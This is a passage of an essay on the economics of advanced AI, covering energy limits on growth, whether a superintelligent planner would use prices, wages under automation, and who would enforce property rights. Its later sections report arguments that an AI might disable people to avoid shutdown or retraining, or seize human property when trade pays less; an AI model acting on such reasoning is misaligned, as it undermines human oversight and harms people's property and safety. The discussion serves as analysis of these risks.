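Nuclear power wouldn't help for much longer, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. By the standard formula for thermal radiation, new heat equal to 1 percent of incoming sunlight would warm the Earth by about 1°C, and 10 percent would warm it by about 9°C, even before ice melted or clouds changed. Solar panels add less heat, since they mostly capture energy that would have warmed the ground anyway, but dark panels on a bright desert still absorb extra sunlight. Protecting people or wildlife would mean ending the growth of energy use on Earth well before it reached the level in the table's last row. Even without that goal, machines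 would have to keep their equipment cool.

Materials could limit growth sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that building enough solar power for a 100-fold rise in energy use would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper with today's designs, roughly three times all known and estimated resources. They expect engineers to extract copper from poorer ores or find substitutes. Binder adds that mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even much more expensive minerals would do little to slow growth. At today's costs, an economy that relied on solar power, batteries and nuclear plants instead of fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one year to double, so thirteen doublings would take up to 26 years.

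Output could keep growing after energy use stopped growing if machines did more with each unit of energy. Each doubling in efficiency would allow one more doubling of output. Machines could also move into space. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times the energy available on Earth, enough for another 31 doublings. That would take 31 years at one doubling a year, if factories in space could grow as fast as those on the ground.

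On Earth, then, output could double every year for perhaps a decade or two before reaching the energy limit. The economy that Hanson describes, which doubles every month, would reach it in little more than a year, close to his own guess that this era would last a year or two. When rapid growth ended, the economy would be thousands of times larger than today's and could stay roughly the same size for centuries, as many farming societies did.

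## Whether superintelligent systems would still use prices, trade and firms

An economy thousands of times larger than today's might not have a market. Its machines could trade with one another, or a single system could direct them all.

Rudolf Laine expects capital to matter more than ever after AGI. In the comments under his essay on the subject, a commenter called quila asked why strong superintelligence would coexist with an economy at all. Laine answered that even great abundance is finite, so something has to determine who gets what. If many actors traded with each other, he would strongly expect them to use prices, even if no human ever saw those prices, because prices carry information. He granted that this argument fails if one superintelligence runs a command economy, but he thought it far from clear that things would end up exactly that way.

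quila did expect that outcome. The first superintelligent agent would control everything within reach, so it would have nobody to trade with, and it could find better ways than trade to gather information. Laine then asked why there would be exactly one superintelligence if AI improved gradually. From that point they were arguing about how many superintelligences there would be, and hardly about economics.

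A superintelligence that no rival could oppose is called a singleton. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists the singleton among topics that economists have neglected, though he considers it science fiction for now. But economists have argued for a century about whether a planner could replace markets, and much of that argument applies to a singleton.

### What prices do

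*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) traces the debate back to Ludwig von Mises. He argued in 1920 that if nobody owned mines and machines privately, nobody would trade them, so they would have no real prices and a planner couldn't tell which uses were wasteful. In the 1930s Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set the prices itself, raising the price of steel when steel ran short and lowering it when unsold steel piled up. Consumers could still choose what to buy.

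Hayek replied to Lange in 1945 with an argument about scattered knowledge. A planning board wouldn't know, for example, which lorry will drive home half empty tomorrow. Prices let others act on such knowledge without having it. If a tin mine floods, tin becomes more expensive, and a manufacturer on another continent uses less of it without hearing about the flood.

Much of this argument depends on human limits. People can't put everything they know into words, and no human planner could take it all in. A superintelligence with sensors in every lorry might overcome both problems. It would still have a limited amount of tin and need some way to compare the uses of tin, but that doesn't require separate owners.

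Conflicting goals are a bigger obstacle to planning. A factory owner who can get more electricity by exaggerating her needs has a reason to do so, however intelligent the planner is. A price discourages this because she has to pay for what she requests. A superintelligence could avoid the problem in its own factories by building machines that report honestly, but it couldn't do that with machines belonging to a rival clever enough to hide things from it.

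### When central control would be more efficient

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a model of a firm to study when AI would favour central control. In one of their examples, a chain of cafés, a manager who owns her café has a strong reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she keeps more of the gain. Headquarters can coordinate the cafés it controls, which makes each manager's efforts λ times as valuable. Without headquarters, a manager could still achieve a fraction α of the value her efforts have before any gain from coordination.

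If there are N similar cafés and headquarters can process information about K of them, central ownership is certain to be better when

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For 100 cafés and an α of one half, the condition works out as follows.

| Cafés headquarters can handle | Central ownership is certain to be better if coordination multiplies value by more than |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15.1 |
| 50 | 3.0 |
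| 100 | 1.5 |

AI makes central control more attractive by letting headquarters handle more cafés and by turning the manager's unwritten knowledge into data that headquarters can own. When that knowledge can't be turned into data, local ownership is always better in the model, as Hayek would have expected. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig already see signs of centralisation. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock.

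Tamay Besiroglu and his fellow researcher Ege Erdil discussed central planning in an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. Besiroglu pointed out that a chief executive's brain is no bigger than an employee's, whereas an AI planner could be orders of magnitude larger than the systems it directs. But a larger economy is also more complicated, so the planner would have more to process. The same is true in the formula, where if the chain grows to 1,000 cafés while headquarters learns to handle 100 instead of 10, coordination still has to multiply value about 15-fold. Patel suggested that Apple could probably plan the economy of Uruk, an ancient Mesopotamian city, but not today's world economy. Erdil guessed that planning would not be optimal even after AGI, though he doubted that anyone had thought the question through in detail.

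AI could also give local owners knowledge that headquarters now holds. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that a franchise's headquarters often has the knowledge that is hardest to write down, such as how to run supply chains and marketing. If AI gave a café owner those skills, she might not need the franchise. He also doubts that a model of one firm can support sweeping conclusions about command economies.

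That doubt seems justified. Local ownership has an advantage in the model because managers work harder when they share the gains, but machines that shared headquarters' goals would not need that incentive. So the model may understate how far a single superintelligence would centralise its own operations. But the model includes no rival headquarters, so it can't show whether one system would end up in charge of everything.

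Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local even in an economy run entirely by AI. Signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover has to react to danger by itself. Local decisions don't require a market, though, because a rover working for a central planner can steer around a rock without owning property.

### Prices inside a single planner

Even a planner with perfect information would probably use something like prices. For example, a superintelligence might have 100 units of energy to divide between computing and construction. If it values x units spent on computing at 20√x and y units spent on construction at 10√y, it does best by giving 80 units to computing and 20 to construction. One more unit of energy would then be worth about 1.12 in either use.

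Economists call this number a shadow price. The planner could send it to millions of machines and tell each one to use more energy only for purposes worth at least 1.12 a unit. The machines could then make sensible decisions without describing their circumstances to the planner.

This arrangement would not be a market, because no machine would give anything up to get energy, and none could refuse a transfer or save the proceeds for its own projects. In a market, the seller keeps the payment, so prices affect who has power as well as how people use resources.

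Laine partly blurs this difference when he suggests that "coherence theorems" could explain why a single medium of exchange is useful. These results in decision theory show, roughly, that an agent must value everything on one consistent scale to avoid choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. They are a reason to expect shadow prices inside any capable agent, including a singleton, but not a reason to expect a second owner for it to trade with.

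### Whether firms would grow or shrink

A great deal of planning already happens inside companies. In 1937 Ronald Coase explained that firms exist because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find a supplier, negotiate, write a contract and check the goods. A firm does a job itself when directing the work costs less than buying the result.

For example, a carmaker could make a seat for $100 plus $10 in management costs, or buy one for $95 plus $20 in the costs of finding and checking a supplier. Making the seat is $5 cheaper, so the firm makes it. If AI cut both kinds of overhead by nine tenths, making the seat would cost $101 and buying it $97, so the firm would buy. If AI cut only the management costs, the firm would keep making seats. AI could therefore make firms either larger or smaller.

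Patel expects firms to become much larger. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Erdil and Besiroglu, he imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies wouldn't pursue private aims as employees do, and they would send what they learned back to a central "mega-Sundar", which might justify spending $100 billion a year on computing power. Such a firm could also copy whatever expertise it needed instead of paying another firm for it. If copying its supplier's experts let the carmaker make seats for $95 too, its total cost would fall to $96, and it would stop buying them.

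Patel doesn't think one firm must absorb the whole economy. Following the writer Gwern Branwen, he argues that a firm's internal planning needs an outside test, which profits and losses provide. Without it, a giant firm could become very efficient at making things nobody wanted. Firms might also keep valuable data that others couldn't copy without stealing it. He is only 25 percent sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

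Some superintelligences would need an outside test less than others. One whose only goal was to build telescopes could measure its success by counting them, but one that served people would have to find out what they wanted, and letting them shop is a good way to do so. Much as Lange proposed, people might keep shops and spending money even if one system planned all production.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, focus on the costs of using markets. They expect AI agents to compare prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance very cheaply. Because an agent's time costs little, it could start negotiating with many landlords a year and a half before its owner's summer holiday. It could also help people rank thousands of jobs or homes, which would make some matching systems practical that now require too much effort from users.

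AI agents could make some markets work worse. If everyone's agent sends out hundreds of tailored job applications, employers may find it harder to choose well. Sellers may respond to clever shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare.

This research is about AI that works for human buyers and sellers. Shahidi and colleagues explicitly leave superintelligence aside, and Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) assume in their slides for *The Coasean Singularity?* that people will still have wants and use markets to satisfy some of them. Superintelligences might search and negotiate at almost no cost. But they would still have to guard against cheating, and they could be as good at deceiving each other as at detecting deception.

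### How AI agents trade today

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated classic economic experiments with language models instead of people. The models traded in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both make offers. Each buyer had a private limit on what the goods were worth, and each seller had a private cost. Human traders in these experiments tend to approach the price at which supply equals demand, although none of them can calculate it. The models approached it more slowly or not at all, so they achieved fewer of the possible gains from trade.

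A market can lose some of those gains. Suppose, for example, that four buyers value an item at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and four sellers can supply it at costs of 3, 5, 7 and 9. If the two buyers who value the item most trade with the two sellers who have the lowest costs, the total gain is 10. But if the buyers at 10, 8 and 4 trade with the sellers at 7, 5 and 3 respectively, the total gain is only 7, even though three trades take place instead of two.

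Different rules might suit AI traders better. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) compares several kinds of market, each with four buyers and four sellers. In one kind, a central procedure collects sealed offers and matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. In theory, this market should do well because, unlike in a double auction, traders don't have to decide when to make or accept an offer.

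Struski and colleagues also found large differences between model families. Such differences can do damage when AI systems bid for work. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies auctions in which language models compete to answer queries. It notes that low bids do harm only when bidders lower them by different amounts, because queries can then go to the wrong model. A model whose answer is worth 10 should beat one whose answer is worth 8, but it loses if it bids 7 and the other bids 7.6.

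AI agents can also shop carelessly. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), they accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never chose the third. A business in such a market could gain more by replying quickly than by offering a better price.

Another experiment concerns markets such as car repair, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares AI agents with human subjects from a 2011 study. When buyers couldn't verify what they had received, human sellers earned an average of 2.4 units per period and AI sellers with no stated objective earned 2.0. When buyers could verify it, human sellers still earned 2.0, but the AI sellers earned only 0.7. In some other versions, the AI sellers lost money.

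These results are a reason for caution about letting today's models shop for people. They are weak evidence about superintelligence, which would be unlikely to buy from the first seller to respond. They don't support planning either, because models that trade badly might also plan badly. The experimenters also assume that each agent has its own money and interests, which is what Laine and quila disagree about.

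### One superintelligence or several

quila thought that two superintelligences could coexist only through an odd coincidence. The second would have to appear before the first could begin to affect things on the other side of the planet. This assumes that superintelligence arrives at a definite moment and can turn intelligence into control almost immediately.

Another commenter expected early AGIs to be excellent at some things and poor at others, so that several might develop side by side. The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) gives an economic reason to expect more than one. In a co-written essay for the *Minnesota Law Review*, he argues that the AI industry is not a natural monopoly. Training the world's best AI is enormously expensive, but training an equally good one six months later is cheap. User data also matters less than it did, so a popular product gives its maker less of an advantage.

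Goldstein's argument applies to companies that improve their products at roughly the present pace. If AI research became ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal a five-year lead today. But even a huge lead in software might not let one system control the world straight away. It might still depend on other people's chip factories and power plants, and it would need some physical means of stopping its rivals. Several superintelligences are most likely to coexist if followers catch up faster than the leader can turn its lead into control.

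### Trade, war or a merger of goals

If several superintelligences had different goals and controlled different resources, Laine's case for prices would be much stronger. Comparative advantage could give them a reason to trade, but they might instead fight or merge into a single system.

Suppose two superintelligent systems want the same 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 20 units, and each system has an even chance of winning the remaining 80. Each would get 40 units on average by fighting, so both would prefer to split the resources equally and get 50.

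A peaceful division is harder to maintain if A is growing faster. Say A will have a 90 percent chance of winning next year. It could then expect 72 from a war, so it would reject any deal that left B more than 28. B would do better to fight now, when it can expect 40, unless A can bind itself to a fairer division. Explosive growth could make this problem common, because small differences in growth rates would quickly become large differences in strength.

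A "value handshake" is one way for A to bind itself. If A wants telescopes and B wants gardens, they could both change their goals to value both in agreed proportions, or build a joint successor with those goals and hand everything over to it. A would then have no reason to exploit its strength. quila expects superintelligences to do something like this, and the result would again be a single planner.

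Trade requires much less trust than a handshake. The parties don't have to know each other's goals, but they have to check that goods arrive and have some way to punish theft, such as a court, retaliation or the loss of future business. A handshake requires each party to verify that the other has changed its goals in every copy of itself and kept no hidden backup that could restore the old ones. Software is easier to inspect than a human brain, but someone can read every line of a program without understanding what it will try to do. The parties might find it easier to trust a joint successor if both watched it being built, though they would still have to give it real control of their factories and weapons. War remains possible when trade and handshakes fail because it requires no verification.

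So quila's conclusion could come true without one system defeating all the others, if superintelligences could easily verify a merger and needed many resources to keep guarding against each other. If guarding took few resources, they might prefer to keep their own goals and trade. They might also merge only partly, for instance by creating a joint force to prevent war while keeping separate property.

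None of these arrangements would automatically protect people. The commenter who expected several superintelligences also thought that humanity would almost certainly not survive their rivalry without a stable system to prevent violence, because current technology so strongly favours attackers. He suggested that a pact between two powerful superintelligences might be enough. quila asked why such a pact would protect anyone except its signatories. It might if one of them cared about people, or if people owned something the superintelligences couldn't easily take.

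## Whether people would keep wages and property

Even if machines kept trading, people would need an income to buy from them. Most people now earn theirs by working. Economists who expect this to continue after AGI often cite comparative advantage, which would give people something to trade even if machines were better at everything.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Suppose an AI can write 10 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook five meals. In the time it takes to cook a meal, the AI could write one report, but the person could write only a fifth of one. So she can cook five meals and sell them to the AI's owner for two and a half reports. She gets more than the one report she could have written in that hour, and the owner gives up two and a half reports instead of the five the AI could have written in the time it would need to cook those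 meals.

If the AI became a thousand times faster at both jobs, it would still give up one report for each meal it made, so the same trade would still benefit both sides. This is why people offer comparative advantage as a guarantee that there will always be work for humans.

But the principle is only that both sides can do better by trading than by not trading. They may still not earn enough to live on. The example also assumes that an hour the AI spends cooking is an hour it can't spend writing. Kulveit points out that the owner of an AI can start another copy. The owner then gets the meals without giving up any reports, and pays only to run the second copy. Restrepo finds that wages end up at the cost of the compute that could replace the worker, and that cost could be very low.

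Suppose an AI costs $0.10 an hour and does in 36 seconds what a person does in an hour. The AI can then do an hour of human work for $0.001, so a person doing the same work would earn at most a cent in a ten-hour day. Intensive farming needs roughly a tenth of a hectare to feed one person. Solar panels on the same land could generate around 900 kilowatt-hours a day, worth $90 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If landowners charged what the panels would earn, the worker couldn't afford enough land to grow her own food.

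Employers probably wouldn't hire a human worker, even if AI time were expensive. If an AI could do an hour of her work in 36 seconds, a minute of its time would cost more than her hour was worth. Someone would also have to explain the task to her and check the result, and if that took the AI more than 36 seconds, it would be quicker for the AI to do the work itself.

Trammell made a related point in a June 2026 discussion with the economist Alex Imas and Patel. Companies today often keep a person on a job that AI could partly do, because one unreliable step can ruin the product. Once AI is faster and more reliable than people, companies would remove the last human step for the same reason.

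### Byrnes's trilemma

Byrnes guesses, based on how much calculation a human brain does, that a superhuman AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour to run at today's prices. But if AGI were scarce, its owners could charge far more than that. At a rent of $1,000 an hour, 36 seconds of AI work would be worth $10. If a person could do the same work in an hour, her hour would also be worth $10, provided that hiring her took almost none of the AI's time.

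In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), Byrnes argues that two well-tested principles give opposite answers about the price of AGI. The first is that labour keeps its value however many workers there are, which implies that AGI that can start companies and invent products should stay expensive. The second is that goods get cheaper as factories make more of them. Since AGI consists of chips, electricity and robots, this implies that it should become cheap.

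Because both forces would act at once, he expects supply and demand to keep rising together until factories and solar panels cover the Earth, with the economy growing by much more than 100 percent a year.

That contradicts a third principle, that economies never grow so fast. Byrnes calls this a trilemma, because anyone who expects AGI has to give up at least one of the three principles. An economist would be inconsistent to predict that wages will be good because labour always keeps its value, that AI will be cheap because manufactured goods always get cheaper, and that the economy will grow 3 percent a year.

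People's earnings would depend on whether supply or demand grows faster, which the trilemma doesn't determine. Lately demand has grown faster. Patel says that an H100, an Nvidia chip, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though better chips exist, because smarter models have made computing more valuable. But we should expect a temporary shortage when demand jumps and new chip factories take years to build, and Byrnes himself expects AI to end up cheap.

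One commenter replied that both price principles can hold if growth is fast enough, because prices are high or low only relative to other prices. For example, wages might fall from $30 to $3 an hour while the price of a machine-made coat fell from $30 to $0.03. An hour's work would then buy 100 coats instead of one. The worker could buy less only of things whose prices had fallen by less than 90%, such as housing where the law limits building. This fits the trilemma, since the commenter gives up the principle that growth is never extremely fast.

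However, the commenter's workers keep their wages through jobs in which they don't compete with machines, such as joining rich people's entourages, singing at birthday parties, and serving as notaries or jurors, roles the law reserves for humans. Byrnes had compared hiring a human for an ordinary job after AGI to hiring a moody seven-year-old, which no sensible company would do when it could use another copy of its best AI. But he accepts that human customers might still want human workers.

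### Work valued because a person does it

Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, calls this kind of work the relational sector. It could include doctors as well as ballerinas. AI might do a doctor's paperwork, read the scans and choose the treatment, but if patients will pay extra to hear the diagnosis from a person, the doctor still has a job.

In one of Imas's experiments, people bid real money for an art print. When there was one copy, they valued it much more highly if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the human-made print lost a lot of its value, while the AI-made print was worth about the same. Imas thinks buyers of the unique print felt a connection to the artist. The experiment is good evidence that some people will pay for human work when a machine could make the same object. It also suggests that they pay less when the connection is weaker,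 so the result may not extend to workers who serve hundreds of customers a day.

He doesn't claim to know how large the relational sector would become. Economists have very little data on what people would pay to keep a human in most jobs, and they have been wrong before. In the early nineteenth century, the economist David Ricardo correctly foresaw that machines would take over many jobs of his time, but not that people would spend the savings on services, which would create new jobs.

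Patel noticed that this kind of work can't support people by itself. People would buy from machines as well as from each other, but machines that build factories wouldn't buy services such as a barista's in return. Suppose people have $100 between them and no outside income, and each year they spend half their money on one another's services and half on machine-made goods. They would have $50 left after one year and about 10 cents after ten. Byrnes also concludes that work for other people can move wealth between humans but can't add to their total.

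If people own the machines, the money they spend on machine-made goods returns to them as profit. The labour share then depends on how quickly they have enough of those goods. Suppose people spend $50 on human services and $50 on machine-made goods, and machines then make a thousand times as much while the amount and price of human services stay the same.

| | Value of each machine-made item | Spending on machine-made goods | Share of spending on human services |
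|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | $50 | 50% |
| Buyers soon have enough | 1/10,000 | $5 | 91% |
| Buyers keep finding new things to want | 1/100 | $500 | 9% |

Trammell thinks the last row is more likely, though he concedes that it could go either way. He imagines a Mongolian economist around 1400 who might predict that automation would give people all the yurts, yogurt and horse rides they wanted, and that they would spend the rest of their money on singers. But people invented many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

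Some owners may always want more capital. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which builds data centres. Imas replied that industrialists usually want admiration too, and have often spent their fortunes on things like libraries. Trammell answered that people who always want more capital also save more, so they would eventually own most of the wealth. In the past, death and careless heirs broke up such fortunes. Longer lives could remove that limit, and the labour share might then depend on the tastes of a few people who wanted few human services.

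The law could also reserve some jobs, such as judge and legislator, for humans. Trammell thinks these restrictions would be temporary, because countries with more efficient AI-run political systems would tend to outcompete the others. That could take a long time if keeping human judges put a country at only a slight disadvantage. But these jobs would employ few people, so most adults would still need another source of income.

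### Living on property and transfers

In *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, say that wages may fall below what a person needs to survive. They still expect most people to become much richer, because people also receive income from rent, profits, pensions and welfare payments.

Barnett and colleagues use child labour as a historical example. Poor farming families needed their children to work. As machines made families richer, parents sent their children to school, and governments banned most child labour. Children lost their wages but lived better. They think adults could stop working in the same way.

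They also compare humanity to the citizens of Qatar, with machines in the place of migrant workers. Migrants make up about 94 percent of Qatar's workforce, but citizens receive most of the welfare benefits, including a minimum pension of over $5,700 a month and retirement from the age of 50. They calculate that if the American economy and its tax revenue grew only tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

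That sum is about 13 percent of an economy ten times the size of today's, so the country could afford it, but whether anyone would pay it is a political question. Barnett and colleagues note that rich countries have spent a growing share of their income on welfare for a century, even though the wealthy would have preferred lower taxes. But during that century governments needed workers, and workers could strike. Qatari citizens also have a state that enforces their privileges. Humans would have the same protection only if the police, the army and the tax office still answered to them.

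The promise is also strongest for citizens of rich democracies. A country with no AI companies and little foreign property might have nothing to tax. Trammell told Patel that such countries should buy shares in the global economy early, perhaps through a government fund. He would also have them train workers, but not rely on training, because AI might arrive faster than people could learn to use it.

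Owning a little could be enough if growth were explosive. At a return of 30 percent a year, $1,000 would grow to about $190,000 in 20 years. But Trammell and Patel note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Their essay revisits the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality keeps growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past because, as the rich accumulated more tools, each tool earned less, like the baker's extra ovens, and wages rose, which limited inequality. But if robots can use the tools, that limit disappears.

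The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth, and all wealth earned the same return, the figure for income would rise to 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Returns probably wouldn't be equal. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and a modest house doesn't help produce chips or robots. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of household-held publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1 percent. Rich investors can also buy into private companies before the public can.

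Fast growth makes small differences in saving much more important. Suppose two families start with equal wealth, and one reinvests 90 percent of its returns while the other reinvests 60 percent. If both earn 5 percent a year, the first family is about one and a half times as rich after 30 years. If both earn 50 percent, it is about 26 times as rich. The second family's wealth has still grown more than 2,000-fold, but it has much less influence than the first over what the economy does.

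Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep, globally coordinated tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme. A country that acted alone would soon lose its investors. If an investor has the same amount of capital in two countries and one raises its tax, he can put all his new investment in the other. With an annual return of 5 percent, he would have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the other after around a decade, but with a return of 100 percent this would take less than a year.

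Governments could give people shares as well as money. Imas worries that people who live on government payments would be at the mercy of whoever was in power, while shareholders would have property of their own. But it would be hard to choose the right shares. If a government gave everyone stock in today's leading AI company, most of the profits might go to a robotics firm that doesn't exist yet. Imas thinks the problem would be smaller if AI became like electricity, which enriches the companies that use it more than the ones that supply it, because a broad collection of shares would then be enough.

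Laine worries more about what money could do than about poverty. Money can't easily buy talent now. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, had far more money than SpaceX for most of its history and still fell behind. Once anyone with enough chips can run a thousand copies of the best engineer, wealth turns directly into results. People who start without money then lose their best way to catch up, which is being unusually good at something.

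In Laine's best case, the world resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil. People live well, but their position depends on what their families owned when AGI arrived. He thinks generosity could end material poverty. If American billionaires gave 1 percent of their wealth to foreigners, their wealth would have to double about 16 times before that share could provide $500,000 for everyone on Earth, which would take about 16 years at one doubling a year. But people living on gifts would have little power over the givers. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments would also have less reason to listen to people they no longer needed.

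Another writer objected that saving for the time after AGI might be a poor plan, because a planned economy, a war or a loss of control over the machines could make the savings worthless. Even if the savings kept their value, a person might hardly notice the difference between owning a planet and owning half of one. Laine replied that he hadn't meant to give financial advice. He was concerned that people would lose the power their labour gives them.

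### Who would enforce property rights

All these incomes depend on owners' claims still being honored after machines do the work. A share in a company is mostly an entry in a database. It has value because a court will order the company to pay and police can act if it refuses. Kulveit criticizes economic models that take secure property for granted, and this criticism is strongest here, since AI could end up running the database, the court and the police.

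If those systems reliably obeyed a human government, property would be as safe as the government made it, which might be very safe in a stable democracy. But a ruler with automated police could confiscate a rival's shares without needing thousands of officers to cooperate. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

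Trammell and Patel argue that ordinary people could keep some power without being useful as workers. A person has power if production can't continue without her or if she can do enough damage. AI might enable many people to do damage, for example with engineered viruses. They hope societies could find a less dangerous way to spread power widely enough for everyone to have a say in the laws.

A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied in the comments that viruses threaten people much more than a state that runs on machines. Such a state might also see a large, free population as a danger and want fewer people. The co-author expects AIs to end up owning most capital, because new kinds of property would appear quickly and AIs would understand their value first. People could then lose their share of the economy through ordinary, legal sales.

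If the machines obeyed nobody, they would need their own reasons to respect human property. One hopeful argument is that people need very little. Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence could leave us that light and take the rest.

Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would need some reason to leave a gap for Earth, even though Earth gets only a tiny fraction of the sunlight. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Arnault wouldn't miss $77, but he doesn't give it to everyone who asks. Comparative advantage wouldn't give the AI a reason to leave the gap, because it could do more with the sunlight than with anything people could make for it in return. Similarly, solar panels on the field in the earlier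 calculation could earn $90 a day, while its tenant earned a cent.

Yudkowsky is right that a superintelligence would lose something by sharing even a little of its wealth with people. But if it cared about people even slightly, it would matter a great deal that the loss was small. His argument therefore counts against the idea that wealth alone would make a superintelligence generous. He is also pessimistic about whether its makers could give it some concern for people, which is a separate question.

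The law might give AIs a selfish reason not to take human property. Hanson has argued that if many AIs relied on the same legal system to keep peace among themselves, they would hesitate to rob humans, because each would wonder whether it might be next. Retired people already benefit from something similar, since younger and stronger people rarely try to abolish their property rights.

However, a legal system can protect one group and exclude another. European settlers in North America enforced one another's land titles while taking land from Indigenous peoples. AIs could agree on a rule that protected only AIs, especially if everyone could easily tell who was covered. Hanson's argument is stronger if humans and AIs own companies together, use the same contracts and borrow from the same banks, because then nobody could cancel the humans' claims without damaging the AIs' claims too.

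Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib proposed in 2024 that governments should create such ties by giving AIs legal rights. They describe a conflict in which each side has a reason to strike first. People might shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from theirs, so the AI may want to disable them first. People who expect this have more reason to shut it down. A promise not to harm the AI wouldn't help much if the AI couldn't rely on it.

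Salib and Goldstein want AIs to be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. An AI could then work for pay and spend the money on its own goals. Each trade would be small, but if the two sides fought, both would lose all future trades. Suppose an AI could gain $50 billion by seizing human property. If trade earned it $10 billion a year, and it discounted the future at 10 percent a year, future trade would be worth about $100 billion to it. If trade earned it only $1 billion a year, future trade would be worth about $10 billion, and the AI would gain more by seizing the property.

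The proposal works best while AIs need people to run power plants and repair machines. It could make the early years after AGI much safer, and habits and institutions from those years might last. But as machines learned to do those jobs, trade with people would be worth less to AIs, and rights alone wouldn't restore its value.

Property rights for AIs could also speed up owner replacement. An AI that works around the clock, spends little on itself and reinvests its earnings would behave like the family that saves 90 percent of its returns. After a few decades, AIs might own nearly everything without stealing anything. Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on what AIs may own for this reason, but an AI that couldn't own much would have less to lose by breaking the law. A government might try to avoid both problems by letting AIs own property and taxing it, as Trammell and Patel would tax rich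 humans, but it would have to start while it could still collect the tax.

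## What capability, revenue, jobs and output show so far

AGI that can also do physical work hadn't arrived by late 2026. But AI had improved enormously and companies had spent huge sums on it, so we can compare the record with what we'd expect before AGI under each of the four views.

| View | Growth of output before AGI | What else we should see |
|---|---|---|
| The economy soon ends | ordinary | possible sudden leaps in ability, with or without much revenue |
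| Explosive growth | ordinary until machines can do most tasks, then rising | fast-growing investment and revenue |
| Gradual displacement | ordinary or rising | firms handing decisions to AI, and a falling labour share |
| Bottlenecks | ordinary | ability rising much faster than adoption and profits, and good pay for the tasks machines can't do |

Ordinary growth of 2 to 4 percent a year is compatible with all four views, so it doesn't help distinguish between them, but the other measures might.

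### The olympiad forecasts

The clearest testable disagreement Yudkowsky and Christiano found was over whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school mathematics competition, by the end of 2025. In late 2021 Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16 percent chance. Christiano first said less than 4 percent, then looked at old problems and the scores needed for a medal and raised his estimate to 8 percent, his final number in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

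Google and OpenAI both achieved gold-medal results in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that the forecast had come true. Both men had thought it unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had. On this evidence alone, someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved only to about 52 to 48 in Christiano's favour. Christiano accepted this arithmetic but added that neither had thought very carefully about the question, so it would also be reasonable not to change one's view much.

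He had said in advance that if he lost, he would raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 percent and expect powerful AI sooner. But he didn't think a gold medal would reveal much about whether progress is smooth in fields where many companies compete, because few people had invested in proving theorems by computer. He had also thought a gold medal could come well before AI had a massive effect on the economy. One commenter believed most people working in deep learning would have given odds higher than 16 percent, so you didn't need Yudkowsky's theory to make his forecast.

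The gold result also looked less abrupt by the time it came, since it was a large advance on what AI could do in 2021 but a small one on what it could do a year earlier. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), written just before the competition, points out that Google's AlphaProof had already solved four of the six problems in 2024.

### Ability, revenue and investment

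METR measures AI by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of three and a half minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached about three and a half hours, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in a test in March 2026. That is at least a 270-fold increase in three years. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so it can't tell whether the trend has since sped up.

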